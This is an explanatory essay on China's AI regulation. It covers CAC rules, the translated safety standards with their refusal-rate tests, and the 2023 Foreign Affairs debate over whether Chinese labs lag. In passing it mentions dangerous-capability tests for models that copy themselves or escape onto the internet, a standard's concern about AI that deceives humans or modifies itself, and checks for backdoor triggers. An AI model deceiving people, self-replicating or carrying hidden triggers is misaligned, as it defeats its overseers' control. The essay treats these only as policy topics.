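# CSET, DigiChina and Helen Toner on China's AI rules and caution

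## The claim that China does not restrain AI, and who disputes it

Some people in American technology policy have long argued that China places few limits on its artificial intelligence (AI) companies, so the United States would fall behind if it regulated its own. Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook made a version of this argument to the Senate in 2018, warning that restrictions on work such as facial recognition would leave American firms behind Chinese competitors with different rules, according to Transformer's 2026 history of the argument, *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. Three researchers, Helen Toner, Jenny Xiao and Jeffrey Ding, disputed the argument in *Foreign Affairs* in June 2023. Readers who don't know Chinese can check part of the dispute because two American research projects, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) and DigiChina, publish translations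 of Chinese policy documents.

### Schmidt, Altman and Wang

Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, made the claim most bluntly in 2021: "China is not busy stopping things because of regulation." *The Illusion of China's AI Prowess* (Toner, Xiao and Ding, 2023) quotes the remark in order to rebut it. Schmidt chaired the National Security Commission on AI, which warned in 2021 that the United States was not ready for Chinese competition. In an undated interview with CEPA, a policy institute, he called Europe's lead in regulation "dangerous" for the West's contest with China. He also mentioned Beijing's "recent crackdown on Chinese Big Tech", but as a sign of centralised power, not as a brake on Chinese companies. Schmidt opposed the six-month pause in AI development that critics of the industry proposed in the spring of 2023, arguing that it would benefit China, Prakash (2023) reported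 in Fortune.

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, raised China at a Senate hearing on 16 May 2023. Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* of the hearing shows that he was answering Senator Peter Welch, who wanted a new federal agency for digital technology and asked what perils its designers should keep in mind. Altman said the agency might slow American industry so much that "China or somebody else makes faster progress", and might burden start-ups and open-source projects with requirements that only large companies could meet. In context, the remark about China is a caution about how to design a regulator, though quoted alone it sounds like a warning against regulation. Altman had proposed such an agency himself earlier in the hearing. It would license AI systems above a certain level of capability and revoke the licences of developers who broke its safety standards. Models would have to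 pass tests for dangerous abilities, such as copying themselves and escaping onto the internet, and outside auditors would check the results.

Altman's emphasis had shifted when he appeared before the Senate again two years later, in May 2025. He told Senator Ted Cruz that America's lead over China was "not a huge amount of time" and asked for "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down", Fortune (2025) reported.

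Alexandr Wang, the founder of Scale AI, which prepares training data for AI developers, said in May 2023 that the United States was in "a relatively precarious position" and had to move fastest. On 6 June, at a summit his company organised for government officials, he added: "We're risking America falling behind" (Bloomberg Law, *Scale AI CEO Says US Risks Losing AI 'Ammunition' Edge to China*, 2023). Wang had a commercial interest in raising alarm. Scale AI had won a $249 million Defense Department contract in 2022, and Semafor described him as a familiar figure in Washington who pressed hawkish views on China on lawmakers. In these warnings he talked about speed, data and investment, but made no claim about what Chinese regulators do.

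Opponents of particular bills have since used the argument. In 2024 California's legislature considered SB 1047, which would have made developers test powerful models for safety before release. Transformer reports that a campaign website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". In May 2026 President Trump called off the signing of an executive order on AI a few hours before the ceremony, saying that he did not want to "get in the way of that lead" over China. He signed a slimmer version on 2 June. Sheehan (2026) replied in *Trump's AI Order Won't Stymie U.S. Competition with China* that China had largely caught up with the United States during four years in which it had "the world's most extensive and burdensome AI regulations".

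American politicians have also cited China's regulation of AI as a reason for the United States to regulate it. In 2023, the same year others argued against regulation on the grounds that China was not regulating, Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, announced plans to regulate AI. In doing so, he called China's efforts a "wake up call" and warned against letting a rival write the world's rules.

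Three questions of fact lie underneath, and evidence on one does not settle the others:

- **Does China regulate AI?** Schmidt's sentence amounts to a denial, and anyone can test it against the legal texts.
- **Do the rules slow Chinese labs?** Here the texts are not enough. A country can have many rules and fast labs, if officials enforce the rules lightly or apply them to public products and leave research alone.
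- **Do the rules address frontier risks?** These are dangers from the most capable AI systems, such as loss of human control or help with mass-casualty weapons. A regulator could screen every chatbot for political content and never test one for what it can tell a user about pathogens.

The question about frontier risks deserves more attention than it usually gets in the American debate. The licences Altman proposed targeted abilities such as self-replication and the design of new biological agents. If China censors its chatbots heavily, that is a good answer to Schmidt, but a weaker one to someone who fears that only American labs would have to stop for dangerous-capability tests. Censorship rules do not require those tests.

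### CSET and DigiChina

CSET is a policy research centre at Georgetown University, founded in 2019 to study emerging technology and national security. It combines translation with data analysis, employing China specialists across its teams and a data science group that has sorted about 3,000 Chinese military contracts for AI. Toner described this approach in a 2025 ChinaTalk interview, *Helen Toner Takes the Reins at CSET*, and said that other Washington institutes had since taken up similar translation and data work. CSET staff also brief officials and help congressional offices with legislation. For instance, they questioned the Biden administration on whether it had the information needed to enforce limits on American investment abroad.

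The CSET researchers who doubt the Chinese threat to AI leadership do not come from a circle that plays down competition with China. Transformer traces key work on the October 2022 export controls, which limit China's access to advanced chips, to people who had overlapped at CSET and the White House science office. They included Jason Matheny, CSET's first director. CSET has received funding from Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with global catastrophic risks, which Transformer names as its own main funder.

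DigiChina is smaller and works more closely with the legal texts. Specialists at several universities, consultancies and think tanks started it informally, then took it to New America, a think tank in Washington. It later moved to Stanford's Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance. Graham Webster is its editor in chief, and Rogier Creemers, a China scholar at Leiden University, is a cofounder. In Stanford's *Q&A with Graham Webster of the Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance*, from before the 2020 presidential election, Webster counted more than 40 contributors and more than 80 translations and analyses. He said that China's political system is often opaque, but that the government publishes a great deal for anyone who reads Chinese. He was responding to a view he often heard in Washington, that Chinese technology policy is secret and outsiders cannot know it.

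That defence is limited because published texts show what officials require and how they justify it, but not how often they waive a requirement. Translation nearly settles whether China regulates AI, but it is only a starting point for answering the other two questions.

Both projects continued after the 2023 debate, though their subjects changed somewhat. The DigiChina newsletter published five items between January and April 2023 and another five between August 2023 and May 2025. The later ones include an analysis of China's new AI safety institute and a forum in which eight specialists, including Toner, interpreted a message on AI from Xi Jinping to the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership. In 2025, Toner said that she was hiring at CSET for work on frontier AI and that a paper on the automation of AI research was forthcoming. She also said that most of her colleagues did not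 share the expectation, common in the AI safety community she comes from, that human-level AI is imminent.

### Toner, Xiao and Ding

Toner spent nine months in Beijing in 2018, studying Mandarin and the Chinese AI industry. She has been at CSET since it opened and became its interim executive director in 2025. She sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023, including when the *Foreign Affairs* essay appeared. The essay opens with a remark by OpenAI's chief executive and disputes the fear behind it.

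Toner's seat on OpenAI's board gives readers two reasons to be cautious. A director of a leading American lab benefits if people believe that American labs lead, and a call for regulation can suit a large company. At the May 2023 hearing, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus warned of rules so burdensome that only big firms could meet them, which would keep small rivals out. But the rules that Toner and her co-authors wanted would have bound OpenAI, and their case relied on facts about Chinese models and Chinese law that others can check.

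Jeffrey Ding is a political scientist who studies how technologies spread through an economy. *China's AI Implementation Gap* focuses less on who invents a technique than on how widely firms adopt it, and finds China weak at adoption, partly because of regulatory obstacles. Ding's earlier interest in the question makes him a natural critic of claims about Chinese supremacy, but it also gives him a thesis to defend. Jenny Xiao brought contacts inside the Chinese industry, including a chief executive who spoke to her privately about censorship. A survey of Chinese language models supplied much of the essay's evidence.

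### How China makes rules for AI

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, wrote most of the country's AI rules. Its main job is controlling online content. According to Sheehan (2023), in *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, the CAC usually gets the Party leadership's approval for a topic, drafts a text with help from scholars and think tanks, and then brings in other ministries as co-signatories, which gives them a stake in enforcement. Xi sets broad priorities, but Sheehan found no sign that he had managed the AI rules in detail.

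Chinese rules take several legal forms, though English-language commentary often calls them all "laws". Strictly speaking, a law is passed by the National People's Congress, the legislature, as the Personal Information Protection Law was in 2021. The CAC and the ministries issue lower-ranking rules on their own authority, with titles such as "provisions" or "measures". These also bind companies, and a department can write or replace them much faster than a law. A standard is a technical document that sets out how a company can meet a rule, for example how to test its training data. Companies and researchers help officials write the standards, so the practical details of a vaguely worded rule can be worked out after it takes effect.

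China's main AI rules are departmental rules. The State Council, roughly a cabinet, announced in June 2023 that it would prepare a draft AI law, but by June 2026 China was still regulating AI through separate rules for separate problems. Sheehan says the official catchphrase for this approach is "small, fast, flexible".

The first major set of rules, dated 31 December 2021 and in effect from March 2022, covers recommendation algorithms, which choose the posts, videos or products a user sees. The Party had turned against these algorithms in 2017, when it saw that the news apps of ByteDance, later known for TikTok, were taking over its power to set the public agenda. Platforms must therefore "uphold mainstream value orientations" and manually adjust lists of trending topics to fit official priorities. Other provisions have little to do with censorship. After journalists and academics documented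 how delivery apps pushed couriers to rush dangerously, the drafters added protections for workers whose schedules are set by algorithms. Users gained the right to turn off recommendations and to get an explanation when an algorithm seriously affects their interests.

The same rules created a filing system for algorithms. A provider whose algorithm can sway public opinion or mobilise people must register it with the CAC, state which datasets it used for training, and submit a self-assessment of the algorithm's *anquan*, which means both "safety" and "security" in Chinese. The CAC then publishes a short version of the filing. Some companies have had to file more than five times for a single app. At the first meetings over these filings, according to people whom Sheehan cites, CAC officials understood so little of the technology that company staff resorted to metaphors to explain it. The officials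 learned on the job, and later rules reused the filing system.

The deep synthesis rules followed on 25 November 2022 and took effect in January 2023. "Deep synthesis" means using algorithms to generate or alter text, images, audio and video. The technology company Tencent had promoted the phrase as a milder substitute for "deepfakes". Providers must label synthetic content that could mislead the public, check users' real names, and prompt users to get consent before editing another person's face or voice. They must also keep content to "the correct political direction" and file their algorithms.

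Five days after the CAC finished this text, OpenAI released ChatGPT. It runs on a large language model (LLM), an AI system trained on large amounts of text to produce text. Training adjusts billions of numbers inside the model, called parameters, until the model is good at predicting how a passage continues. The model answers a question by building a reply piece by piece rather than retrieving it from a store of approved sentences, and the reply can be fluent but false. Chinese content control therefore works poorly on LLMs. A censor can delete a post or block a word, but no provider can read in advance everything a chatbot might write. Labels, the main remedy for deepfakes, do little to solve this problem.

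The 2022 rules already covered most text generators, so Schmidt's description was out of date before the American debate of 2023 began. But Sheehan identifies control of information as the overriding aim, followed by the social effects of AI and China's ambition to lead the field by 2030. The closest his survey comes to a provision on frontier risks is a set of ethical norms from September 2021, in which an expert committee under the science ministry wrote that humans should keep control of AI. Those norms were guidance, while the binding rules of the period dealt with recommendation feeds, pricing, the treatment of couriers and faked content.

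The Party can ignore its own regulations whenever it likes, and some foreign analysts dismiss even the binding rules for that reason. But companies, which have to file the algorithms, must still obey those rules. On 11 April 2023 the CAC published its Draft Measures on generative AI for comment, which proposed new duties on training data and the accuracy of model output. DigiChina sent its readers an English translation the next day.

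## What the translated rules and standards require

The Draft Measures have 21 articles. Huang, Toner and colleagues (2023) translated them for DigiChina as *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)* and printed the Chinese text below the English. Later in April, all four translators joined six other specialists in a DigiChina forum, *How will China’s Generative AI Regulations Shape the Future?* (Webster, Toner and others, 2023), to forecast how the draft would affect Chinese AI companies. Many of the forecasts cite particular clauses, and readers can check which of these remain in the final version, the Interim Measures, which the CAC and six other agencies issued in July.

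### The draft and the forecasts of April 2023

In DigiChina's English, Article 2 of the draft applied the rules to "the research, development, and use" of generative AI products, and also to services for the public. Toner thought it would be unusual to hold researchers to such demanding standards, and noticed that the later articles all addressed providers of products and services. The mismatch may come from the translation. The Chinese sentence reads more naturally as applying the rules only to those who develop or use generative AI products to serve the public in mainland China. In *Navigating China’s regulatory approach to generative artificial intelligence and large language models*, Zou and Zhang (2025) nonetheless interpret the draft as reaching beyond public services.

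Article 4 required output to reflect the "Socialist Core Values", the Party's official list of ideals, and banned obscenity, incitement to separatism, and anything that might upset the economic or social order. Creemers pointed out that the CAC had issued very similar rules for all kinds of online content since 2014. The article also introduced a new requirement that generated content "shall be true and accurate". Kimball Chen, a student editor at DigiChina, objected that language models cannot tell which statements are true. If the clause passed unrevised, Chen expected Chinese companies to spend more than Western ones on moderating data and output. Sheehan took the clause as evidence of haste. The drafters of the deep synthesis rules had been thinking of deepfakes, and after ChatGPT appeared the CAC had to write new rules for chatbots. Sheehan noted that a duty of accuracy makes sense for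 a chatbot but not for an image generator.

Article 5 held a provider responsible, as the producer, for everything its system generated. This included output that reached users through a programming interface (API), which lets another company's software send requests to a model and receive its answers. A developer can supply many apps this way without knowing what they do. Toner called the rule "appealingly simple", since European policymakers had struggled for months over how to divide responsibility between developers and their customers. But she thought it would make developers liable for their customers' choices, such as how to design an app or restrict its users. She disclosed that she sat on the board of OpenAI, which sells access to its models through an API.

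Article 7 required providers to keep material that infringed intellectual property out of their training data, obtain consent for personal information or find another legal ground for using it, and "ensure the data's veracity, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity". Developers typically collect training data by copying huge numbers of web pages, many with unclear copyright status. Toner wrote that Chinese teams would probably struggle to assemble datasets large enough to keep pace with foreign competitors, though the rule might push them to build better filters, which could eventually become an advantage. Caroline Meinhardt, another DigiChina contributor, also thought the article called mass web scraping into question, but she was unsure how strictly officials would enforce it.

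Article 6 required a security assessment and an algorithm filing before release. Under Article 15, a provider that found prohibited output after release had three months to retrain the model, or take similar steps, to keep it from recurring. Sheehan was more interested in the filing, which the CAC could now extend to chatbots, than in the new duties. He compared writing a new rule for every new application to a game of whack-a-mole, but thought each rule gave the regulator more experience and reusable tools.

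Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, doubted that the CAC could enforce the rules, because its keyword filters would not work on chatbots. He expected the rules to act mainly as a deterrent at first, leaving more than 20 companies and organisations to work out for themselves how to keep their models politically acceptable without making them dull.

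Creemers considered industrial policy as well as the draft. Creemers predicted that Chinese services would face censorship but would also develop within existing industries. Baidu had already announced partnerships with carmakers and makers of household goods for its chatbot, Ernie. Creemers expected this to lead to narrower products for specific tasks, because people don't usually ask cars or household appliances for political opinions.

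### What changed in July 2023

AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) gives the final text in a translation by China Law Translate. Several of the strictest duties in the draft had become weaker or narrower:

| Subject | Draft Measures, April 2023 | Interim Measures, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Article 2: research, development and use, plus public services (in DigiChina's translation) | Article 2: public services only, with an express exemption for research and for uses not offered to the public |
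| Accuracy | Article 4: output "shall be true and accurate" | Article 4: providers take "effective measures" to increase accuracy, depending on the type of service |
| Responsibility for output | Article 5: the provider, including for output through an API | Articles 9 and 22: still the provider, including through an API |
| Training data | Article 7: providers "ensure" truth, accuracy, objectivity and diversity | Article 7: providers take "effective measures" to increase them |
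| Before release | Article 6: assessment and filing for public services | Article 17: assessment and filing only for services that can sway opinion or mobilise people |
| Prohibited output | Article 15: prevent a repeat within three months | Article 14: act promptly, correct the model and report to the authorities, with no fixed deadline for retraining |

The change from "ensure" to "effective measures" matters a good deal because no company can guarantee the truth of billions of pages, but it can document the steps it took to improve them. Toner's forecast of a data shortage lost much of its basis in the text, but not all, because the duties on intellectual property and consent survived almost intact. The final rules also encouraged public platforms for training data, which would ease a shortage if officials built them. Chen's forecast depended explicitly on a clause that the drafters rewrote.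 The *Foreign Affairs* essay appeared in June, between the two versions, so it could cite only the stricter text.

Other forecasts held up better after the revision. As Sheehan expected, officials kept the filing system, though they applied it to a narrower group of services. They also kept the liability for API output that had worried Toner. Creemers had based his forecast on censorship and industrial policy. The new text relaxed neither, and its exemption for systems not offered to the public gave companies another reason to build for factories and offices. Triolo doubted the regulator's abilities, and rewording the rules could not resolve that doubt.

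Zou and Zhang attribute the narrower scope and lighter duties to comments the CAC received during public consultation. The process took about three months from first draft to final approval. Zou and Zhang also find that the final version puts more emphasis on developing the industry, and cite the legal scholar Wang Liming, who argued that the greatest danger for China was falling behind technologically. The word "interim" in the title signals that officials expect to revise the rules after seeing how they work in practice.

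### From rules to tests

The Interim Measures don't define an effective measure. TC260, a national standards committee for cybersecurity, did most of that work and published its main technical document in February 2024. Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei and the AI developer Zhipu helped draft it. CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), a translation of the document, shows what a provider has to do before it files.

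The document lists 31 risks. Eight concern the socialist core values, starting with incitement to subvert state power, and nine concern discrimination. Five are commercial, such as disclosing trade secrets, and seven are violations of other people's rights, such as defamation. The remaining two are inaccurate and unhelpful answers in fields with higher safety requirements, such as medicine.

A provider first samples each proposed source of training data and must reject any source in which more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", a category that covers 29 of the 31 risks. After filtering, people check at least 4,000 random items from the whole collection, and at least 96% must be free of the listed risks. Software then checks at least a tenth of the data, and 98% of that portion must pass.

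To test the finished model, the provider writes at least 2,000 questions covering all the risks and updates them at least monthly. It draws 1,000 of them, and at least 900 of the answers must be free of those risks. The model must also refuse at least 285 of 300 questions that it ought to refuse, and may refuse no more than 15 of another 300 that it ought to answer. The second set must include questions about China's political system, its history and its "heroic martyrs", so a chatbot that avoids political subjects altogether would fail. Companies may run the assessment themselves, in which case their managers sign the report.

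These numbers are a reason to reconsider Toner's forecast. The duty to ensure that data was true had become a sampling test that allows some failures and screens mostly for prohibited content. Filtering at this scale still costs money, but a provider can keep a source that is 4% "unhealthy" and clean it.

The same document contains a short passage on frontier risks. Providers must "pay close attention to the long-term risks" of generative AI and exercise caution toward systems that may be able to deceive humans, copy themselves or modify themselves. They must also watch for uses such as writing malware or making biological or chemical weapons. The passage sets no test or threshold, and the 31 risks do not include these dangers.

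A national standard based on this document took effect on 1 November 2025. CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026) translates the final text, which keeps the list of 31 risks and the 90% pass rate for answers, and adds inspections for backdoors, meaning hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. But the numerical tests for refusals and for filtered training data are now in an appendix of reference methods, and the passage on long-term risks is missing from both the main requirements and the list of risks. The 2024 passage is therefore not evidence of a current requirement, though one standard is too little evidence to conclude that Chinese officials have stopped worrying about those risks.

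### Safety or security

CSET translated *anquan* as "safety" in most places in these documents, although the Chinese drafters used "security" in their own English title. CSET reasoned that the text deals mainly with accidents and unforeseen problems, and less with deliberate abuse or sabotage. The distinction is not clear-cut, because the standard also requires providers to suspend users who repeatedly enter prohibited material.

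Alex Colville of the China Media Project argued in 2025 that English-speaking readers saw agreement where little existed. Jack Clark, a cofounder of Anthropic, had written that "China cares about the same safety risks as us". Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment had described a "surprising consensus" between Chinese and foreign developers after 17 Chinese companies signed a pledge on AI *anquan* in December 2024. Colville found that ten of those companies had contributed to the standard that took effect in 2025, which puts violations of socialist core values at the top of its list of risks. A leading body in the drafting process also helped write a set of sample test questions that treats advocacy for human rights as a possible threat to state power. Colville concluded that the signatories probably understood *anquan* as political security first.

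Colville also asked three Chinese chatbots to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. Models from Zhipu and DeepSeek did not name any and described the government's efforts to protect ethnic cultures. Alibaba's model recommended some, along with government-sponsored initiatives.

The best reply is that the 2024 document uses *anquan* to cover subversion, deception by AI systems and biological weapons. A broad term can include political control without excluding catastrophic risks. Singer's case also rested on what the companies had pledged to do, including a system for testing models, and a company can fear losing control of its models while training them to satisfy the censors. Colville accepts that some of the 31 risks match international standards and that scientists on both sides are right to discuss catastrophic risks. But Colville's argument about the standard itself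 is stronger, because the standard's detailed tests concern content and its final version lacks the passage on long-term risks. Readers can therefore learn very little from the word *anquan* in a title or pledge, and the useful evidence is the list of things a company has to test.

### Drafts that do not bind anyone

In August 2023 a team at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a state think tank, released its own draft of a comprehensive AI law. The draft is a proposal, though in translation it can look much like a law. Concordia AI, which works on AI safety in China, led the English translation. Webster and Zhou, in *Analyzing an Expert Proposal for China’s Artificial Intelligence Law*, and four other contributors to a DigiChina forum examined the draft.

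The scholars proposed a "negative list" of AI activities that would need a government permit before development or release, while everything else would need only a filing. The permit requirement was much closer to the licences Altman had proposed in May than anything in the Interim Measures. But the scholars gave no criteria for the list, as several contributors noticed, so it was unclear whether it would cover a few dangerous systems or much of the industry. Article 43 placed extra duties on providers of foundation models, which are large models that developers can adapt to many uses. These providers would need an independent body, made up mostly of outsiders, to publish a report every year. Articles 25 and 50 called for human control of AI, including when a system operates autonomously.

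Webster warned against treating the scholars' draft as a forecast of the AI law. Scholars had drafted a personal information law in 2005 at the request of a government office, but the effort stalled for years, and little of their text is visible in the law that took effect in 2021. The AI law has moved slowly too, and nearly three years after the scholars' draft, officials were still describing it as work to be done. In March 2026 the head of the national legislature promised to step up research on AI legislation, according to MLex's *China's top legislature flags AI law research, road traffic revisions* (2026). In May the State Council said in its legislative plan, which the National Law Review published in English, that it would accelerate "comprehensive legislation" on AI.

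Drafts can also become outdated before their translations appear. CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services* (2026), dated 12 May 2026, translates a draft from August 2025. CSET notes that China released a final version in April 2026. That version still has "trial" in its title, but it took effect as soon as the ministries issued it, according to the unofficial translation in Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* (2026).

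The ethics review rules also cover AI research, which the Interim Measures leave out. Universities and companies must submit research that poses ethical risks to an ethics committee, which considers, among other things, whether users can control the system and intervene in its operation. Certain projects, including highly autonomous decision-making systems for settings with safety risks, then need a further review by outside experts. The final text adds privacy to the committee's criteria but appears weaker on misuse. The draft required applicants to assess risks from the "misuse, and abuse" of their technology, whereas the corresponding clause in the final version mentions only its expected application.

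### Compliance and missing texts

In a December 2025 overview of its translations of China's standards for generative AI, CSET wrote that the standards reflect the leadership's concern about output that the Party considers objectionable. It added that it was unclear how far companies would follow them while rushing to develop new models. In 2026 CSET repeated this doubt about the more stringent parts of the final safety standard, citing "cutthroat competition" in the industry. It presented no data on compliance in either place, so its remarks are reasons for uncertainty but not evidence that companies ignore the rules.

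China finalised two further standards in April 2025, one on training data and one on data annotation (labelling examples for a model to learn from). Eight months later, CSET had still not found a full public copy of either and could offer only translations of the 2024 drafts. The main safety standard took about two months to appear online. CSET called these delays a step backward in transparency, and they weaken the claim that outsiders can follow Chinese policy by reading what the government publishes.

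The published text of a rule or standard can't show how much compliance costs or how strictly anyone checks it. Under the 2024 document, a provider that fails some of the tests explains why and concludes that it has "partially met" the requirements. The document does not specify whether the CAC may let the service launch anyway.

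## The 2023 Foreign Affairs essay and the survey behind it

Toner, Xiao and Ding tried to judge how much China's restrictions held back its labs partly by looking at what the labs had built. Their *Foreign Affairs* essay, published on 2 June 2023, concluded that Americans overestimated Chinese AI and that this should not stop Congress from regulating. Two months earlier, Ding and Xiao (2023) had surveyed 26 Chinese models in *Recent Trends in China's Large Language Model Landscape*. The essay draws on their data, but the survey's assessment of the Chinese labs was more favorable.

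### How the essay argues

Chinese researchers had told the authors that their country's LLMs were at least two or three years behind the best American ones. Chinese labs also depended on reproducing and adjusting foreign research, so a slowdown abroad would probably slow them too. The authors compared the labs to a cyclist riding in the slipstream of faster ones. Chips, the economy, censorship and regulation also made it harder for China to catch up. The authors therefore argued that American regulation would not give China the lead, even if it slowed American companies, which they doubted it would. They wanted Congress to make enforceable the main parts of existing voluntary guidance, such as the AI Risk Management Framework from the federal standards agency, NIST.

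Their main example of hype was WuDao 2.0, which the state-sponsored Beijing Academy of AI announced in 2021. It had 1.75 trillion parameters, ten times as many as GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 forerunner to ChatGPT. The authors objected that extra parameters do little good without matching data and computing power, and that WuDao reached its total by combining the predictions of several models. In the survey, Ding and Xiao instead described a family of separate models for text and images, and found no paper that clearly documented one with 1.75 trillion parameters. They also wrote that "possible differences" in how researchers worded the test questions made WuDao's scores hard to compare with GPT-3's, whereas the essay stated outright that the wording had made WuDao look better.

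The other main example was Baidu's Ernie Bot. Baidu showed only prerecorded answers at the launch, and early users found that the chatbot made mistakes in basic mathematics and translation. This was fair evidence about one new product, but weak evidence of how fast Baidu could improve it.

Of the 26 models in the survey, 17 were trained on chips from the American company Nvidia and three on Chinese chips. The chip maker for the other six was not identified. The essay calls all of these models LLMs, but the survey also included image and video generators. Reliance on Nvidia left Chinese labs exposed to export controls, although in June 2023 they could still legally rent advanced American chips from cloud providers. This reliance is not in itself a sign that Chinese labs lagged, since American labs used Nvidia chips too.

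The authors argue that censorship makes a chatbot less useful because nobody understands the inner workings of an LLM well enough to remove a single subject cleanly. Training a model to avoid the Tiananmen Square protests may also make it avoid harmless questions. Developers everywhere face this trade-off, but Chinese companies have to be more cautious because they risk severe punishment for a bad answer. One Chinese chief executive joked to Xiao that the country's models are not allowed to count to ten, because eight and nine suggest 1989.

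Chinese labs were using lists of sensitive words to filter their training data two years before the CAC proposed rules for it. In *PanGu-α*, a report on an LLM from Huawei, Zeng, Ren and colleagues (2021) describe discarding web documents that contained more than three of 724 sensitive words. In *Yuan 1.0*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2021) describe using a list of 9,759 words for a model from the server maker Inspur. They removed the whole article for some words and only the paragraph for others. Neither team reported how many of the words were political. Even after this crude filtering, Inspur had five terabytes of text, enough to train its model without using any of it twice.

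Controlling what a finished chatbot writes is harder. In *What We Get Wrong About AI & China*, an interview published the same month as the essay, Ding said that Chinese companies would need an extra stage of censorship after the model produced its answer, a step OpenAI did not need. Ding expected them to turn to business customers instead.

The authors were more careful about regulation itself. They noted that the deep synthesis rules oblige providers to "dispel rumors" spread with their products, and that the April draft would make developers verify their training data. They concluded that the Party's approach "could prove a real impediment". Near the start of the essay, they had written more confidently that Chinese developers "already face a far more stringent and limiting" environment. The translated texts support that claim about how strict the rules are, but the authors had much less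 evidence for their conclusion about the rules' effect. They mentioned start-ups that had moved abroad, partly to escape regulation, but did not name a model that a rule had delayed or stopped.

### The survey of 26 models

Ding and Xiao chose models released between 2020 and 2022, mainly for their size and the computing power used to train them. They read the published papers and announcements, interviewed researchers at leading labs, and followed discussion in the Chinese press and on WeChat and Zhihu. They did not claim to cover every large Chinese model.

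Twelve of the 26 papers or announcements discussed ethics or governance, which Western observers had often assumed Chinese labs ignored. Ding and Xiao quoted Jack Clark, who had written that Chinese papers typically did not discuss bias. Inspur's researchers, however, included examples of Yuan 1.0 producing sexist text when prompted with patriarchal opinions. Other teams warned about fake news or the energy used in training. Ding and Xiao also applied for access to four models or platforms and found that two screened applicants by background and intended use.

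They warned against taking the rhetoric in these papers at face value. A lab can easily add a paragraph on bias, and counting papers cannot show whether anyone changed a model as a result. Ding said in the June interview that the ethics sections mostly dealt with bias, fairness and toxic content, and that Chinese discussion of long-term safety was less developed than Western discussion. One exception was Zhou Zhihua of Nanjing University, who had argued that researchers should not even touch "strong AI", roughly AI with general human abilities.

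### PanGu-α and the shortage of computing

The survey cites PanGu-α as a model that suffered from too little computing. Huawei and its partners released it in April 2021 with 207 billion parameters, having trained it on Huawei's own Ascend chips. According to Ding and Xiao, the team stopped training after 40 billion tokens (words or parts of words) and 796 petaFLOP/s-days of computing, compared with 3,650 for GPT-3. One petaFLOP/s-day is 10¹⁵ calculations a second for a whole day, or about 8.64 × 10¹⁹ calculations.

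A common rule of thumb gives a check on these figures. Each token costs about six calculations per parameter, two to make a prediction and four to work out how to correct the model:

computing ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Petaflop/s-days by the rule | Petaflop/s-days in the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | about 300 billion | 1.7 | 3,650 | 3,650 |
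| Yuan 1.0 | 246 billion | 180 billion | 0.7 | 3,070 | 4,095 |
| PanGu-α | 207 billion | 40 billion | 0.2 | 575 | 796 |

The survey's figures for the Chinese models are higher than the rule predicts, probably because both teams repeated some calculations to save memory. Counting the repeats raises the rule's six calculations to about eight, which gives almost exactly 4,095 for Yuan 1.0 and about 770 for PanGu-α. GPT-3's figure fits the rule without any repeats. If the repeats are left out, PanGu-α used about 16% of GPT-3's computing, and Yuan 1.0, whose figure in the survey is higher than GPT-3's, used about 84%.

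The shortfall means PanGu-α was probably much weaker than its size suggested. Zeng and colleagues reported that its prediction errors were still falling when training ended, and called their models "still under-trained". The essay says that PanGu-α was trained with far less computing than "best practices would recommend". That is fair when PanGu-α is compared with GPT-3, but the stricter standard came later, in 2022, when DeepMind's work on its Chinchilla model suggested training on about 20 tokens per parameter. GPT-3 also fell far short of that.

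A lack of chips does not obviously explain why Huawei trained PanGu-α with less computation than GPT-3. Text was not lacking either, since the PanGu-α team's *PanGu-α Introduction* puts the collection at about 250 billion tokens. Huawei used 2,048 chips, each rated at 256 trillion calculations a second, according to VentureBeat's *Huawei trained the Chinese-language equivalent of GPT-3* (2021). At full speed, they could have matched GPT-3's total computation in a week. No cluster runs at full speed, but at the 45% Inspur reported for its own, Huawei's chips would have needed about 16 days. Instead, the team moved half of them to other experiments partway through. Huawei therefore either had other priorities or could not run its chips efficiently.

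Huawei's engineers later trained a successor, *PanGu-Σ* (2023), on 329 billion tokens in 100 days, with only 512 chips of the same type. The new design used only part of the model for each token, which reduced the computation per token.

The 40 billion figure is also in some doubt. Zeng and colleagues' published settings list 130,000 training steps with 2,048 passages each and another 130,000 with 1,024, at 1,024 tokens a passage, for a total of about 409 billion tokens. The settings may describe a planned run rather than a completed one, because Clark (2021), in *Import AI 247*, also understood the paper to mean that PanGu-α saw "way fewer tokens" than GPT-3, and VentureBeat reported 40 billion. But if the team completed all those steps, PanGu-α used more computing power than GPT-3 and is not an example of a shortage.

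### "Not far behind" or years behind

Ding and Xiao wrote in April that the performance of top Chinese models was "not far behind" the best in the West. In June, with Toner, they wrote that China trailed by "years, not months". Much of the contradiction arises because they measured the gap differently in the two pieces.

The survey measured performance by model size and by scores on standard tests. PanGu-α and Yuan 1.0 both had more parameters than GPT-3 and appeared 11 and 17 months after it, respectively, though the survey puts both within a year. Baidu's ERNIE 3.0, for example, set a record on SuperGLUE, a set of English comprehension tasks. The essay rejects size as a measure when it dismisses WuDao's parameter count. Test scores are little indication of whether a model can hold a useful conversation, which became the standard that mattered after ChatGPT.

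The survey's sample also ended in 2022, and it usually compared models with GPT-3. By June 2023, OpenAI had released ChatGPT and the stronger GPT-4. In the interview, Ding said that Chinese labs had taken one and a half to two years to match GPT-3. That is how long they took to copy a known model, and their lag behind a newer one could be longer or shorter. Ding had also found a gap that parameter counts could not have revealed. None of the 26 models was like InstructGPT, which OpenAI trained with human ratings to make its answers more helpful and less toxic.

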